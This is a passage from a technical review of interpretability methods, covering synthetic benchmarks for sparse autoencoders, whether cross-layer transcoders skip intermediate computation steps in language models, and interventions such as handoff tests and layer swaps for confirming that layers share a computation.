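Larger benchmarks with planted features test whether dictionaries recover those features, not how many layers computed them. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The benchmark pairs the dictionary's latents with features one to one, and measures how similar their directions are and whether each latent is active when its feature is.

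Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types of SAE, with five training runs at each sparsity level, and none recovered the features perfectly. The type with the best recovery reconstructed the activations poorly. Another type reconstructed them well by exploiting the interference between features, without learning the features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same benchmark. An SAE that keeps the 20 strongest latents on each input explained 89.7 percent of the variance, and its similarity to the true features averaged 0.64. An SAE that keeps an average of 100 per input, chosen across a whole batch, explained 89.1 percent, but its similarity was only 0.49. A joint dictionary could therefore have a lower reconstruction error than per-layer dictionaries without having found features the layers share.

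The problem also affects transcoders and crosscoders. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyze these and SAEs in a single mathematical framework, mainly for the case where features rarely occur together. They prove that when a dictionary has more latents than there are features, zero reconstruction error does not determine what the latents represent. In one of their examples, a dictionary reaches almost zero error even though none of its latents points in the direction of a true feature.

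For crosscoders, Tang and colleagues model each layer's activations as a different linear combination of the same underlying features. Jiralerspong and Bricken also use synthetic data with planted concepts, but to compare two models. Neither setup has one layer compute a feature from another layer's output, so neither can be used to distinguish persistence, amplification, joint formation and multi-step computation.

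### A proposal: plant all four cases and score the indicators

A fuller test would plant all four cases in one model and compare every indicator with the correct answer. The test proposed below is not a published experiment.

The correct answer needs two numbers, because the question has two parts. *Write spread* is norm coherence calculated from the amounts of a feature that the MLPs really write. *Dependence* is the share of the feature that would disappear if no MLP could read what an earlier MLP wrote. For the four-layer model, these are:

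| Feature | Write spread | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A in persistence | 1 | 0 |
| A in amplification | 4 | 0.75 |
| A in joint formation | 4 | 0 |
| B in multi-step computation | 1 | 0 |
| C in multi-step computation | 1 | 1 |

Together, the two numbers distinguish the four cases. In amplification, a quarter of A survives because layer 1 reads the original input.

These features are easy to build by hand. Let $u$ be the direction of the input property that causes A, let $v$ be the direction of A itself, and let $w_\ell$ be the share of A that layer $\ell$ should write, with all shares adding up to 1. For joint formation, layer $\ell$ writes

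$$w_\ell\,\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x)\,v.$$

For amplification, layer 1 does the same, but every later layer reads A instead of the input:

$$\frac{w_\ell}{w_1+\dots+w_{\ell-1}}\,\text{ReLU}(v\cdot x)\,v.$$

For persistence, $w_1$ is 1 and the other shares are 0. For multi-step computation, layer 1 writes B, and layer 3 writes C only if both B and a second input property are present. Unequal shares give intermediate values of write spread, such as 2.5 for shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A later layer can also take part of its write from the input and the rest from A, so its dependence on A can fall anywhere between joint formation and amplification.

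The test would score each indicator by its average error and its rank correlation with the correct values. The rank correlation is 1 if the indicator puts the features in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. Both scores are necessary. Suppose the correct spreads are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An indicator that reports exactly half of each has an average error of 1.25 but a perfect rank correlation. One that always reports 2.5 has a smaller average error of 1 but gives no information about how the features differ.

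Perfect dictionaries, with one latent per planted feature, already allow a trial run on the five features in the table. The readings come from the calculations for the four-layer model in earlier sections:

| Indicator | Rank correlation with write spread | Rank correlation with dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Norm coherence, residual stream | −0.30 | −0.82 |
| Norm coherence, MLP outputs | 1 | 0 |
| Path length, PLTs | 0.32 | 0.88 |
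| Path length, CLT that keeps B | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Path length, CLT that skips B | undefined | undefined |

Five features are far too few for the exact values to mean much, but the pattern is informative. Norm coherence on MLP outputs measures write spread perfectly and has no correlation with dependence. On the residual stream, it is wrong by an average of 2 layers and puts the features in roughly the opposite order. Path length in PLT graphs follows dependence fairly closely but is a poor guide to how many layers write a feature. When a CLT skips B, every path has two links, so path length can't rank the features. These indicators measure different things, so their average would be hard to interpret.

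Trained dictionaries will do worse, and the test should measure how much worse. It would train SAEs, causal and acausal crosscoders, PLTs and CLTs, each with fewer latents than planted features, with the same number and with several times as many. It would also vary the sparsity penalty, including the summed and joined rules. Five types of dictionary, three widths, three penalties, four sparsity levels and five random starts make 900 training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 for each SAE, so 900 runs of that length would take 225 to 300 hours. CLTs and crosscoders would take longer to train than SAEs.

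Before scoring an indicator, researchers would have to match latents to planted features and report how many features have no match. Otherwise, a dictionary that finds only the easiest features could get an excellent score. Joint fitting has to be scored differently because it gives one number for a whole dictionary, not one per feature. Researchers could build many models with different average write spreads and check whether the gain from joint fitting ranks them correctly.

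Control dictionaries would help show why an indicator gives a wrong answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests SAE benchmarks with a perfect dictionary built from the true features, and with deliberately damaged ones with random weights or shuffled decoder vectors. If an indicator is wrong even with the perfect dictionary, as norm coherence is on the residual stream, training dictionaries better can't fix it. If it is right with the perfect dictionary but wrong with trained ones, the training is at fault. If a dictionary with random weights gives the same reading as a trained one, the indicator isn't measuring the model.

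Choosing the data is the hardest part. If the input property and A always rise and fall together, nothing in a PLT's training favors the one that the model uses. The test should therefore vary how often one occurs without the other, for example by letting a second input property also cause A in layer 1. It should also vary the number of features per dimension, the share of features whose neurons are split between MLPs, and how often B occurs without C.

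Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a language model. Similarly, an indicator should not be trusted on a language model if it can't rank planted features correctly. Even if it passes this test, it might still fail on a language model, where features may not be single directions and attention also moves information between layers.

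## Do cross-layer transcoders skip real steps in language models?

In the hand-built Boolean model, a CLT reconstructed everything perfectly but left out the second step. It is harder to tell whether CLTs skip steps in language models, because the true steps are unknown. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the source of the Boolean model, gives a general reason to expect skipped steps and presents evidence, described in its abstract as preliminary, from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

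### Why training might favor shortcuts

A CLT needs some latents that read at the first layer to reconstruct the output of the first MLP. Once one of these is active, letting it also write to later layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, whereas activating another latent at a later layer adds much more. The loss also doesn't reward keeping the original model's intermediate features. So if an early latent can predict what a later MLP will write, training tends to have the early latent write it directly, even if the original model computes that output through an intermediate feature.

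Shortcuts may require many more latents, because shallow networks often need many more units than deep ones to compute the same thing. But the penalty applies only to latents that are active on a given token, so a large lookup table adds little to it if only one entry is active at a time, as long as the dictionary has room for the table. The researchers expect CLTs to move a significant part of the computation into early latents, but not necessarily all of it.

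An early CLT latent can replace only some later computation, because it reads the residual stream at one token and writes only at that token. If attention brings necessary information to the token at layer 10, latents that read there before layer 10 can't use it. Shortcuts should therefore be easiest where successive MLPs work on information that is already at the token.

The incentive to skip steps also depends on how training enforces sparsity. If the dictionary keeps a fixed number of latents at each layer, skipping a later latent doesn't reduce the total number of active latents. The incentive arises when sparsity is enforced across all layers together, for example by a loss that sums a penalty over them.

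### Where CLT latents are active

The researchers tested this prediction on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 latents per layer, and tuned both to have about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so that the PLTs, like the CLT, could shift active latents between layers.

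In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents (L0) as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. In the PLTs, L0 was similar at every layer. This is good evidence that the uneven profile comes from the cross-layer decoders and not just from GPT-2's activations.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much latents at each depth contribute to the model's top prediction. If $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges that start at latents in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$, the cumulative contribution up to layer $n$ is

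$$F(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\text{all } \ell}\,\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}.$$

With the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from layers 0 and 1, while with the PLTs the curve rose roughly linearly with depth. The sample was 60 prompts according to the text, but 45 according to the caption under the curves. The text describes an equal split among memorized passages, prompts written for the experiment and sentences from the internet. The discrepancy in sample size is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the CLT and the PLTs.

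A bigger problem is that the two Gemma dictionaries come from different training setups. Hanna and Piotrowski trained the CLT, and Google trained the PLTs for Gemma Scope, so differences in width, sparsity or training data could contribute to the contrast. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, but it measures only where latents are active, not how much they affect the output.

The Gemma 3 transcoders from McDougall and colleagues would allow a closer comparison, but the way the CLTs in that release are initialized complicates it. To save compute, they start from latents of single-layer dictionaries, chosen from the earliest layers first. Each time the procedure chooses a latent, it excludes the later latents most similar to it, as measured by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. This product is high when the later latent is a copy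 of the same feature, but also when it reads that feature to compute a different one. In the multi-step case, the procedure could exclude C's latent because it reads B. Training might restore the latent later, but the CLT would start out biased toward skipping.

### Merging gives the same profiles

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would not determine what the early latents have replaced. The table gives the readings for ideal dictionaries of the four-layer model on a token where all the features of a case are present. As before, the output reads only the finished feature, A or C, and the cumulative contributions count only edges to the output.

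| Case | Active latents by layer, PLTs | Active latents by layer, CLT | Cumulative contribution, PLTs | Cumulative contribution, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Amplification or joint formation | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Multi-step, CLT keeps both steps | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
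| Multi-step, CLT skips a step | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The results for GPT-2 and Gemma resemble the row for amplification and joint formation, where the PLT profiles are level or rise steadily and the CLT profile is concentrated at the start. The CLT skips nothing in joint formation, and in amplification it only merges repeated writes of one feature, as CLTs are designed to do. However, a mixture of many multi-step computations at different depths could produce similar averages. The profiles therefore show that early CLT latents do work that later-layer latents do in the PLTs, but not how much of that work consists of distinct steps.

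The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity, and one of their suggestions could reduce it. They argue that if an earlier and a later layer write nearly perpendicular directions, the later layer is not just amplifying the same feature. One could compare the decoder vectors of a single CLT latent in the same way. A latent that merges copies of A should write similar directions at every layer, while one that skips from B to C should write a new direction at layer 3. The result would be harder to interpret if the latent's decoder directions drift across layers, as those of crosscoder latents do.

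### CLTs that keep later latents

Other CLTs do not concentrate their latents in the first layers. In the 2025 replication, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators mention that the number of active latents was "generally increasing throughout the model before a sharp drop-off" in the last few layers. They give no figures, but this pattern is nearly the opposite of the GPT-2 profile.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more detailed counterexample on GPT-2 small. Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 latents per layer and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Active latents were most concentrated in the later layers, near the prediction. The latent that contributed most to the answer "18" reads at layer 8 and responds to larger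 years in passages full of dates.

These latents may be late because attention first has to bring the digits "11" to the last token. Before then, a latent at that token can't compare the digits with possible answers.

Even so, late latents do not guarantee a faithful account of the model's computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier found neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the given one and promote years after it. The layer 8 latent promotes large numbers almost regardless of the given year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Another latent affects the answer only if the given year is between 6 and 14. Goodfire's latents are therefore relevant to the task, but they divide up the comparison differently than the neurons do.

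Harrasse and colleagues found intermediate latents in CLTs trained with the joined penalty, which should encourage skipping. They trained 12-layer models on five languages and scored each CLT latent by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages. Scores were higher in the middle layers than near the input and output, which suggests that the models use shared representations between language-specific stages. When one model failed to complete "The opposite of 'men' is" in Arabic, its graph lacked a group of latents about men and women that appeared for most of the other languages. Adding that group made the model answer correctly. CLTs can therefore preserve intermediate features that affect the output, though these experiments don't show that they preserve all of them.

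The same-layer pattern that Chatzoudis and colleagues found for image patches is also evidence against a general collapse into early layers. To check which layers' latents matter, they removed parts of the CLT's reconstruction of the last MLP's output. Removing the source layer with the largest contribution reduced ImageNet-100 accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, while keeping only the top four of the 12 source layers gave 80.6 percent. This confirms which parts of the CLT carry useful information, but a CLT that skipped steps could pass the same test, because the removals affect its reconstruction and not the original model's computation.

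### Two accounts of a memorized license

The most concrete evidence for skipping in a language model is a case study of the MIT License, a short software license that appears in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability. The Boolean model paper built graphs for this prediction with the same two Gemma dictionaries.

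In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce the answer. One promotes words related to selling, such as "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form, such as "edit" and "install". The researchers interpret this as the model applying general grammar, with a few memorized associations that correct the prediction towards the exact wording of the license.

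The CLT graph also contains a latent that promotes words related to selling, and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both take their input mainly from latents in layers 0 and 1, which either identify individual tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense-verb latents. Judging by this graph alone, the model seems to look up a memorized passage without using general grammar.

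They then tested whether the verb latents are specific to the license. A language model wrote 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts without them. The latents were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 verb prompts and in none of the controls. Steering the latents in the negative direction made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". It similarly shifted predictions on a license the researchers had made up to forms such as "publishing" and "licensing".

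The made-up license is the most informative part of this test because Gemma can't have memorized it, yet the same latents are active on it as on the real one. If the CLT had merged the verb feature into a latent for the MIT License, that latent couldn't explain the prediction on the made-up license. It would help to know which CLT latents promote present-tense verbs on the made-up license, and whether they are also active on the real one.

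The steering result confirms what the latents write, but it doesn't show that Gemma computes "sell" by the route in the PLT graph. The steered latents are at layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last, so they act on the output almost directly. If a latent raises the scores of present-tense verbs, reversing it should lower them.

The researchers acknowledge that the CLT may be right. Gemma could have memorized the license and recalled it through a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate structure in the PLT graph would be spurious. One of them has also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which makes the CLT graph for this prompt harder to trust. This particular CLT may also have failed to learn the verb feature for reasons unrelated to the penalty. When a reader raised this objection, one of the researchers replied that the loss makes such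 omissions systematic. A single prompt can't settle that, particularly since the project began when the researchers noticed that graphs from the two kinds of transcoder often disagreed.

### Proposed remedies

The researchers think the most promising remedy is to replace the joined rule for decoder norms with the summed rule. The main evidence is Hansen's informal trial on Qwen 3, in which L0 by layer barely changed. We would expect a larger effect if extra writes that add little to the penalty were the main cause of uneven profiles.

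The trial may not be a clean test, however, because Hansen kept the tanh function in the penalty. In the multi-step case, suppose a CLT can either use separate latents for B and C or let one latent write both, with every decoder vector having length 1 and every activation equal to 1. The penalties are then:

| Penalty | Two latents | One latent, joined norm | One latent, summed norms |
|---|---|---|---|
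| Without tanh | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| With tanh | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Without tanh, the summed rule removes all of the advantage of skipping. With tanh, it removes only about an eighth, because the penalty then depends mostly on how many latents are active. Hansen's result is therefore evidence against the joined norm being the cause, but it is compatible with the broader idea that sparsity favors skipping. A better test would remove tanh or choose a scale at which it is nearly linear. Hansen found that the summed rule made this scale harder to set, and suggested adding a separate penalty on decoder norms.

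Another remedy is to let each latent write only to a window of nearby layers. This also makes CLTs much smaller. For an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs 3,240 decoders, but only 390 if each latent can write to at most five layers, including its own. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators list the same restriction as an open question, mainly because it could save compute.

Windows limit how many layers a latent can skip, but they don't ensure that it reads the right input. With a window of two layers, a latent that reads at layer 1 of the four-layer model can't write C at layer 3. But the original input is still in the stream, so a latent that reads at layer 2 or 3 could predict C from it and ignore B. The graph would then have a latent closer to the layer that writes C, but could still lack the link from B. Windows also undo some useful merging, since an amplified feature that four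 layers write would need two latents instead of one.

The researchers also suggest a loss that rewards latents for tracking the activations of real neurons at each layer. In open CLTs for Gemma and Llama, latents that closely match a neuron write less to later layers, which gives the idea some support. But this correlation among trained latents doesn't show that forcing latents to match neurons would restore missing steps. The loss could also make latents harder to interpret in cases of cross-layer superposition, which CLTs are meant to handle, because single neurons then respond to mixtures of features.

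A simpler option is to penalize uneven L0 across layers directly. The researchers point out that this could create unnecessary latents at layers that do little. A persistent feature should have one latent at the layer that computes it and none afterwards, so even L0 isn't always correct.

Hansen's trial seems to be the only reported test of any of these remedies on a language model. Work from 2026 has mostly kept the original approach. Harrasse and colleagues use the joined penalty, as do Chatzoudis and colleagues in one of their three versions. Draye and colleagues evaluate their CLTs by explained variance, replacement score and completeness, but a CLT that skips steps can do well on all three. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Even if such training worked, it could encourage skipping, because shorter paths lose less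 influence to errors.

The closest recent alternative links the latents at neighboring layers instead of letting latents write to much later layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the latents at each layer to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. Training starts at the output and works backwards, with 32 active latents at every layer, so early latents can't replace the computation of later ones. On eight language models, latents at adjacent layers corresponded more closely than in several other kinds of dictionary, including a standard CLT with about the same L0.

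Kaneko and colleagues caution that these measures partly overlap with the method's training objective. The method also predicts the residual stream rather than MLP outputs, so features that merely persist across layers can produce a close correspondence. A test on a model with known steps, such as the Boolean one, would be needed to establish whether the method keeps the steps that a CLT leaves out.

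## Which interventions on the model can confirm that layers share a computation?

The CLT and PLT graphs of the MIT License show Gemma 2 2B arriving at "sell" in different ways, and further measurements on either dictionary can't show which graph is right. In ordinary text, a feature and the input that causes it nearly always appear together, so a latent may read one where the MLP reads the other. To find out which one the MLP reads, researchers have to change one of them inside the model and leave the other alone.

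### Hiding a feature instead of deleting it

The obvious intervention is to delete what one layer wrote and measure how much of the final feature remains. In the four-layer model, deleting layer 1's write removes all of A in both persistence and amplification. Deletion therefore can't distinguish a feature that layer 1 computed alone from one that three later layers built up, because it removes layer 1's own share of the final sum and also changes what the later layers read.

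A handoff test would change only what the later layers read. Layer 1's write stays in the residual stream and counts towards the final result, but the later MLPs receive a copy of the stream without it. (This is a proposal, not an established method, though some published experiments come close.) Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 along the direction to hide, and let $\tilde y_k$ be the output of MLP $k$ during the test. Then

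$$\tilde y_\ell = m_\ell\Big(\tilde x_{\ell-1} - \sum_{k<\ell}(v\cdot\tilde y_k)\,v\Big), \qquad \tilde x_\ell = \tilde x_{\ell-1} + \tilde y_\ell.$$

Everything else, including the original input, reaches the later layers as usual. If the final feature's strength is normally $a$ and is $\tilde a$ in the test, the loss is $1 - \tilde a/a$.

In the four-layer model, this loss equals dependence in the proposed test with planted features. It is 0 for persistence and joint formation, 0.75 for amplification, and 1 for C in multi-step computation, where the direction to hide is B.

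| Final feature | Norm coherence, MLP outputs | Hidden direction | Its similarity to the final feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in persistence | 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| A in amplification | 4 | A | 1 | 0.75 |
| A in joint formation | 4 | A | 1 | 0 |
| C in multi-step computation | 1 | B | 0 | 1 |

The norms and the loss separate these clear cases, but distinguishing less clear ones also requires the similarity column. If layer 1 writes 0.1 of A and layer 2 amplifies it by writing another 0.9, the norm coherence is 1.1 and the loss is 0.9, close to the values in the multi-step row. But the hidden direction is the same as the final one, whereas B and C are perpendicular. If a feature's direction drifts from layer to layer, the similarity falls in between, and someone has to judge whether it is still the same feature.

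The Copenhagen prompt would be a good test case. If the model amplifies the early Copenhagen writes, hiding them should shrink the later Copenhagen writes. If the model takes a step from Copenhagen to Denmark, hiding them should shrink the Denmark writes. Hiding Denmark from the layers that write Copenhagen would show whether the two reinforce each other, as the PLT graph suggests.

### Choosing what to hide

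The test is only as good as the direction $v$, which usually comes from a dictionary. If its cosine similarity to the true direction is $s$, subtracting along it leaves later layers with a fraction $1 - s^2$ of A to read. How much that matters depends on how they respond. So far, layers 2 to 4 have each written 0.25 if they found any A in the stream. Under a proportional rule, they would write the same amounts normally, but layer 2 would write as much A as it reads, layer 3 half as much and layer 4 a third. The losses for amplification are then:

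| Similarity of $v$ to the true direction | A left to read | Loss if any A triggers a full write | Loss under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0 | 0.45 |

A similarity of 0.7 is a common threshold for matching two latents, but here it can make amplification look like joint formation. A loss of zero is therefore weaker evidence than a large loss.

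Overlapping features cause the opposite error. If an earlier MLP also wrote a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to A's, hiding A removes 9 percent of that feature too. If a later layer uses that feature, some of the loss comes from damaging it rather than from hiding A. Researchers can estimate this extra loss by hiding other directions with similar overlaps, or by hiding A's direction on tokens where A is absent. They also have to hide A from attention heads, which could otherwise copy it to another token where later layers read it.

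*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test of single features, using SAE latents on Gemma 2 2B. For each active latent in the residual stream after a layer, Laptev and colleagues found the latents with the most similar decoder vectors in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. They then subtracted one of these predecessors and measured how much the later latent's activation fell. Removing the most similar predecessor switched off the later latent much more often than removing a random one of the five most similar. The activation fell more when only one predecessor was active than when several were.

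When Laptev and colleagues gradually scaled down the predecessors, the later latent's activation fell nonlinearly. They interpret this as a sign that other routes still carry some of the information. The nonlinear drop is consistent with a feature that has several independent sources, but a latent with a threshold can also respond nonlinearly to a single source.

Their intervention deletes the predecessor from the residual stream, so it also removes a feature that merely persists from one layer to the next. A handoff test would subtract the predecessor only from the MLP's input and measure the change in the MLP's output.

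### Layers that push back

A later layer can also respond to a feature by removing some of it, which none of the four cases includes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that this is common. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, what one layer adds to the stream points partly against what the previous layer added, with a cosine similarity that averages about −0.2 and gets as low as −0.4. Layers further apart don't oppose each other on average. The pattern is absent from GPT-2 and Phi, and in OLMo models it develops during pretraining.

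When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the relationship between their directions is not a coincidence. They also found a subspace that the next layer cancels almost one for one, and a smaller subspace that it reinforces. They suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones.

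Decoder norms don't show whether a layer adds A or removes it, because a norm has no sign. If layer 1 adds one unit of A and layer 2 removes half of it, the decoder norms for their MLP outputs are 1 and 0.5. The coherence is 1.5, the same as if layer 2 had added half a unit.

The handoff test can also miss shared computation if it measures only the final strength. Suppose layer 1 writes A with strength 1, layer 2 reads it and adds 0.5, and layer 3 reads it and removes 0.5. Hiding A from layers 2 and 3 stops both responses, so the final strength is still 1 and the loss is zero, although both layers depend on layer 1. It is safer to record how each layer's write changes as well as the total.

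Opposition of this kind may also explain self-repair, in which later components seem to compensate after researchers delete an earlier one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true. They paired each statement with an almost identical one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on the paired statement, and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each step.

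For 68 of these directions, the contribution changed reliably with the size of the intervention, and roughly along a straight line. Lines fitted at three sizes predicted the results at two others, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 68 directions, 52 moved against the main neurons, mostly by opposing the verdict less as the signal weakened. On this account, deletion doesn't recruit a backup. It releases a counterweight that was already at work in the undisturbed model. (The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.)

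A single deletion can thus understate how much an earlier component matters. The straight lines also suggest improving the handoff test by hiding a quarter of the feature, then half, then all of it. A proportional response and a threshold would produce differently shaped curves, and an error in the estimated direction would distort the comparison less.

### Perturbation tests of a replacement model

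Ameisen and colleagues checked their CLT graphs by intervening on the underlying 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of latents. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. The graphs therefore predict fairly well which latents affect which.

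This is less clear evidence about sharing between layers, because of how the ablations worked. A CLT latent writes to several layers, and adding or removing all its writes during a normal run can count its effect twice. If the write at layer 2 causes the write at layer 3 in the original model, changing the first already changes the second. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this by fixing the MLP outputs over a range of three layers at values computed in advance. But that also stops the layers within the range from responding to one another, so the ablations don't test whether those layers pass results to each other.

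The double counting could serve as a test. Suppose we add a latent's four writes of 0.25 while the four-layer model runs normally on a prompt without A. In joint formation, the layers don't respond to the added A, so its final strength is 1. In amplification, layers 2 to 4 each detect A and write another 0.25, for a total of 1.75.

Ameisen and colleagues also note that their interventions are nearly certain to confirm direct edges, because these are linear effects when attention is frozen. Indirect effects provide the informative test. If latent 1 activates latent 2 and latent 2 activates latent 3, inhibiting latent 1 should also weaken latent 3. The correlation of 0.72 includes both direct and indirect effects.

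A second set of experiments applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes one layer later. The two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The best possible rescaling would reduce that error only to about 0.36, so most of it comes from a difference in direction rather than size.

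The discrepancies compound over subsequent layers. The direction of the change becomes less accurate gradually, but its size can be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in size arises because the replacement model lacks normalization. They also often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal activation, rather than to zero, to change the model's predictions meaningfully.

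These errors are largest for long chains of computation, which run through many layers and are where the question of steps matters most. Neither kind of transcoder was clearly better in the experiments. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities to CLTs and a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, though in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. A CLT that merges a chain can therefore predict the effects of interventions about as well as a set of PLTs that represents each step separately.

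### Latents that match single neurons

Researchers can check some latents directly against the model's weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of their latents closely match a single neuron of the original MLP, in both what they read and what they write. These neuron-aligned latents are a minority of each dictionary, but on average they activate more than ten times as often as the others. In late layers they account for over half of all activations, and in the Gemma 3 family their share rises from 58 percent in the smallest model to 83 percent in the largest.

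Neuron-aligned latents also account for most of the agreement between a transcoder and its MLP. The study compared their Jacobians, the matrices that record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the two matrices was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron-aligned latents alone reached the same value, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. An alignment of 0.3 is low, so most of the MLP's local behavior has no counterpart in either group of latents.

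The study reports one intervention result. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Ablating the contributions of the transcoder latents that match those neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

A neuron belongs to one layer, so a latent that aligns with a neuron shows exactly where a write happens. This is good evidence that much of the frequently used structure in late layers is local, meaning that each piece has an identifiable unit in one MLP. But other layers can still write the same feature with their own neurons. Under the proportional rule, one neuron per writing layer is enough to build any of the four cases.

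Neuron alignment is more helpful for finding what a layer reads, because a neuron's input weights are part of the model, while a transcoder's encoder may not read what the MLP reads. If those weights overlap with an earlier neuron's write direction, the two neurons are directly connected. Ahmad and colleagues found that this overlap predicts which later directions respond most strongly to their interventions, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The overlap doesn't predict whether the response will reinforce or oppose the signal, so it helps researchers choose where to run a handoff test but doesn't replace the test. When the earlier neuron is known, researchers can also hide exactly what it wrote without estimating a direction.

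Some of the match may come from how the transcoders learn. In one experiment, initializing the encoders to the neurons' directions raised the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11 to 92 percent, with little loss in reconstruction quality. The share of neuron-aligned latents therefore depends on the transcoder's initialization as well as on the language model. The Jacobian comparison covers only very small changes to the input, and nobody has yet repeated it with larger interventions.

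Neuron-aligned latents are nearly absent in early layers and become common only towards the middle of the model, for reasons that remain unclear. The study suggests that early neurons may respond to more unrelated features, but adds that the early-layer results depend on initialization and training. The latents could also be absent because features are spread over many neurons in one layer or over several layers, or because the transcoders failed to find the right units. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B places nearly all its contributions to the output in these early layers, so the neurons give no independent check on the CLT where one would be most useful.

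### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Deleting or swapping whole layers is a much simpler intervention that needs no dictionary. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model, and the last layers were also sensitive. Both interventions did little damage in the middle layers, where swapping two neighbors did less damage than deleting one layer. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations can happen in either order, but say that this needs more experiments.

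Order doesn't matter in joint formation, so tolerance of swaps is what it would predict. Unfortunately, most of the alternatives predict it too. These are the largest losses that a single deletion or a single swap of neighbors can cause in the four-layer model, using the rule that any A triggers a full write:

| Final feature | Worst deletion | Worst swap of neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| A in persistence | 1 | 0 |
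| A in amplification | 1 | 0.25 |
| A in joint formation | 0.25 | 0 |
| C in multi-step computation | 1 | 0 |

The multi-step computation still works after any swap of neighboring layers because layer 2 is between the two steps, so B is always available when layer 3 runs. A swap breaks a computation only if it reverses two layers that depend on each other. GPT-2 is one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighboring layers, so its tolerance of swaps may not generalize to other models.

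Different versions of the intervention can also give different results. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares interchange, in which two layers trade places, with replacement, in which one layer's weights overwrite another's. Replacement tests whether two layers do the same thing. Joint formation doesn't require that, since each layer can contribute its share with different neurons, so interchange is more relevant. In Qwen3-8B, the two methods picked different layers as safe to remove, and removing the layers picked by replacement did several times more damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, their choices were about equally good. The gap between the methods also grew during training in two Pythia models.

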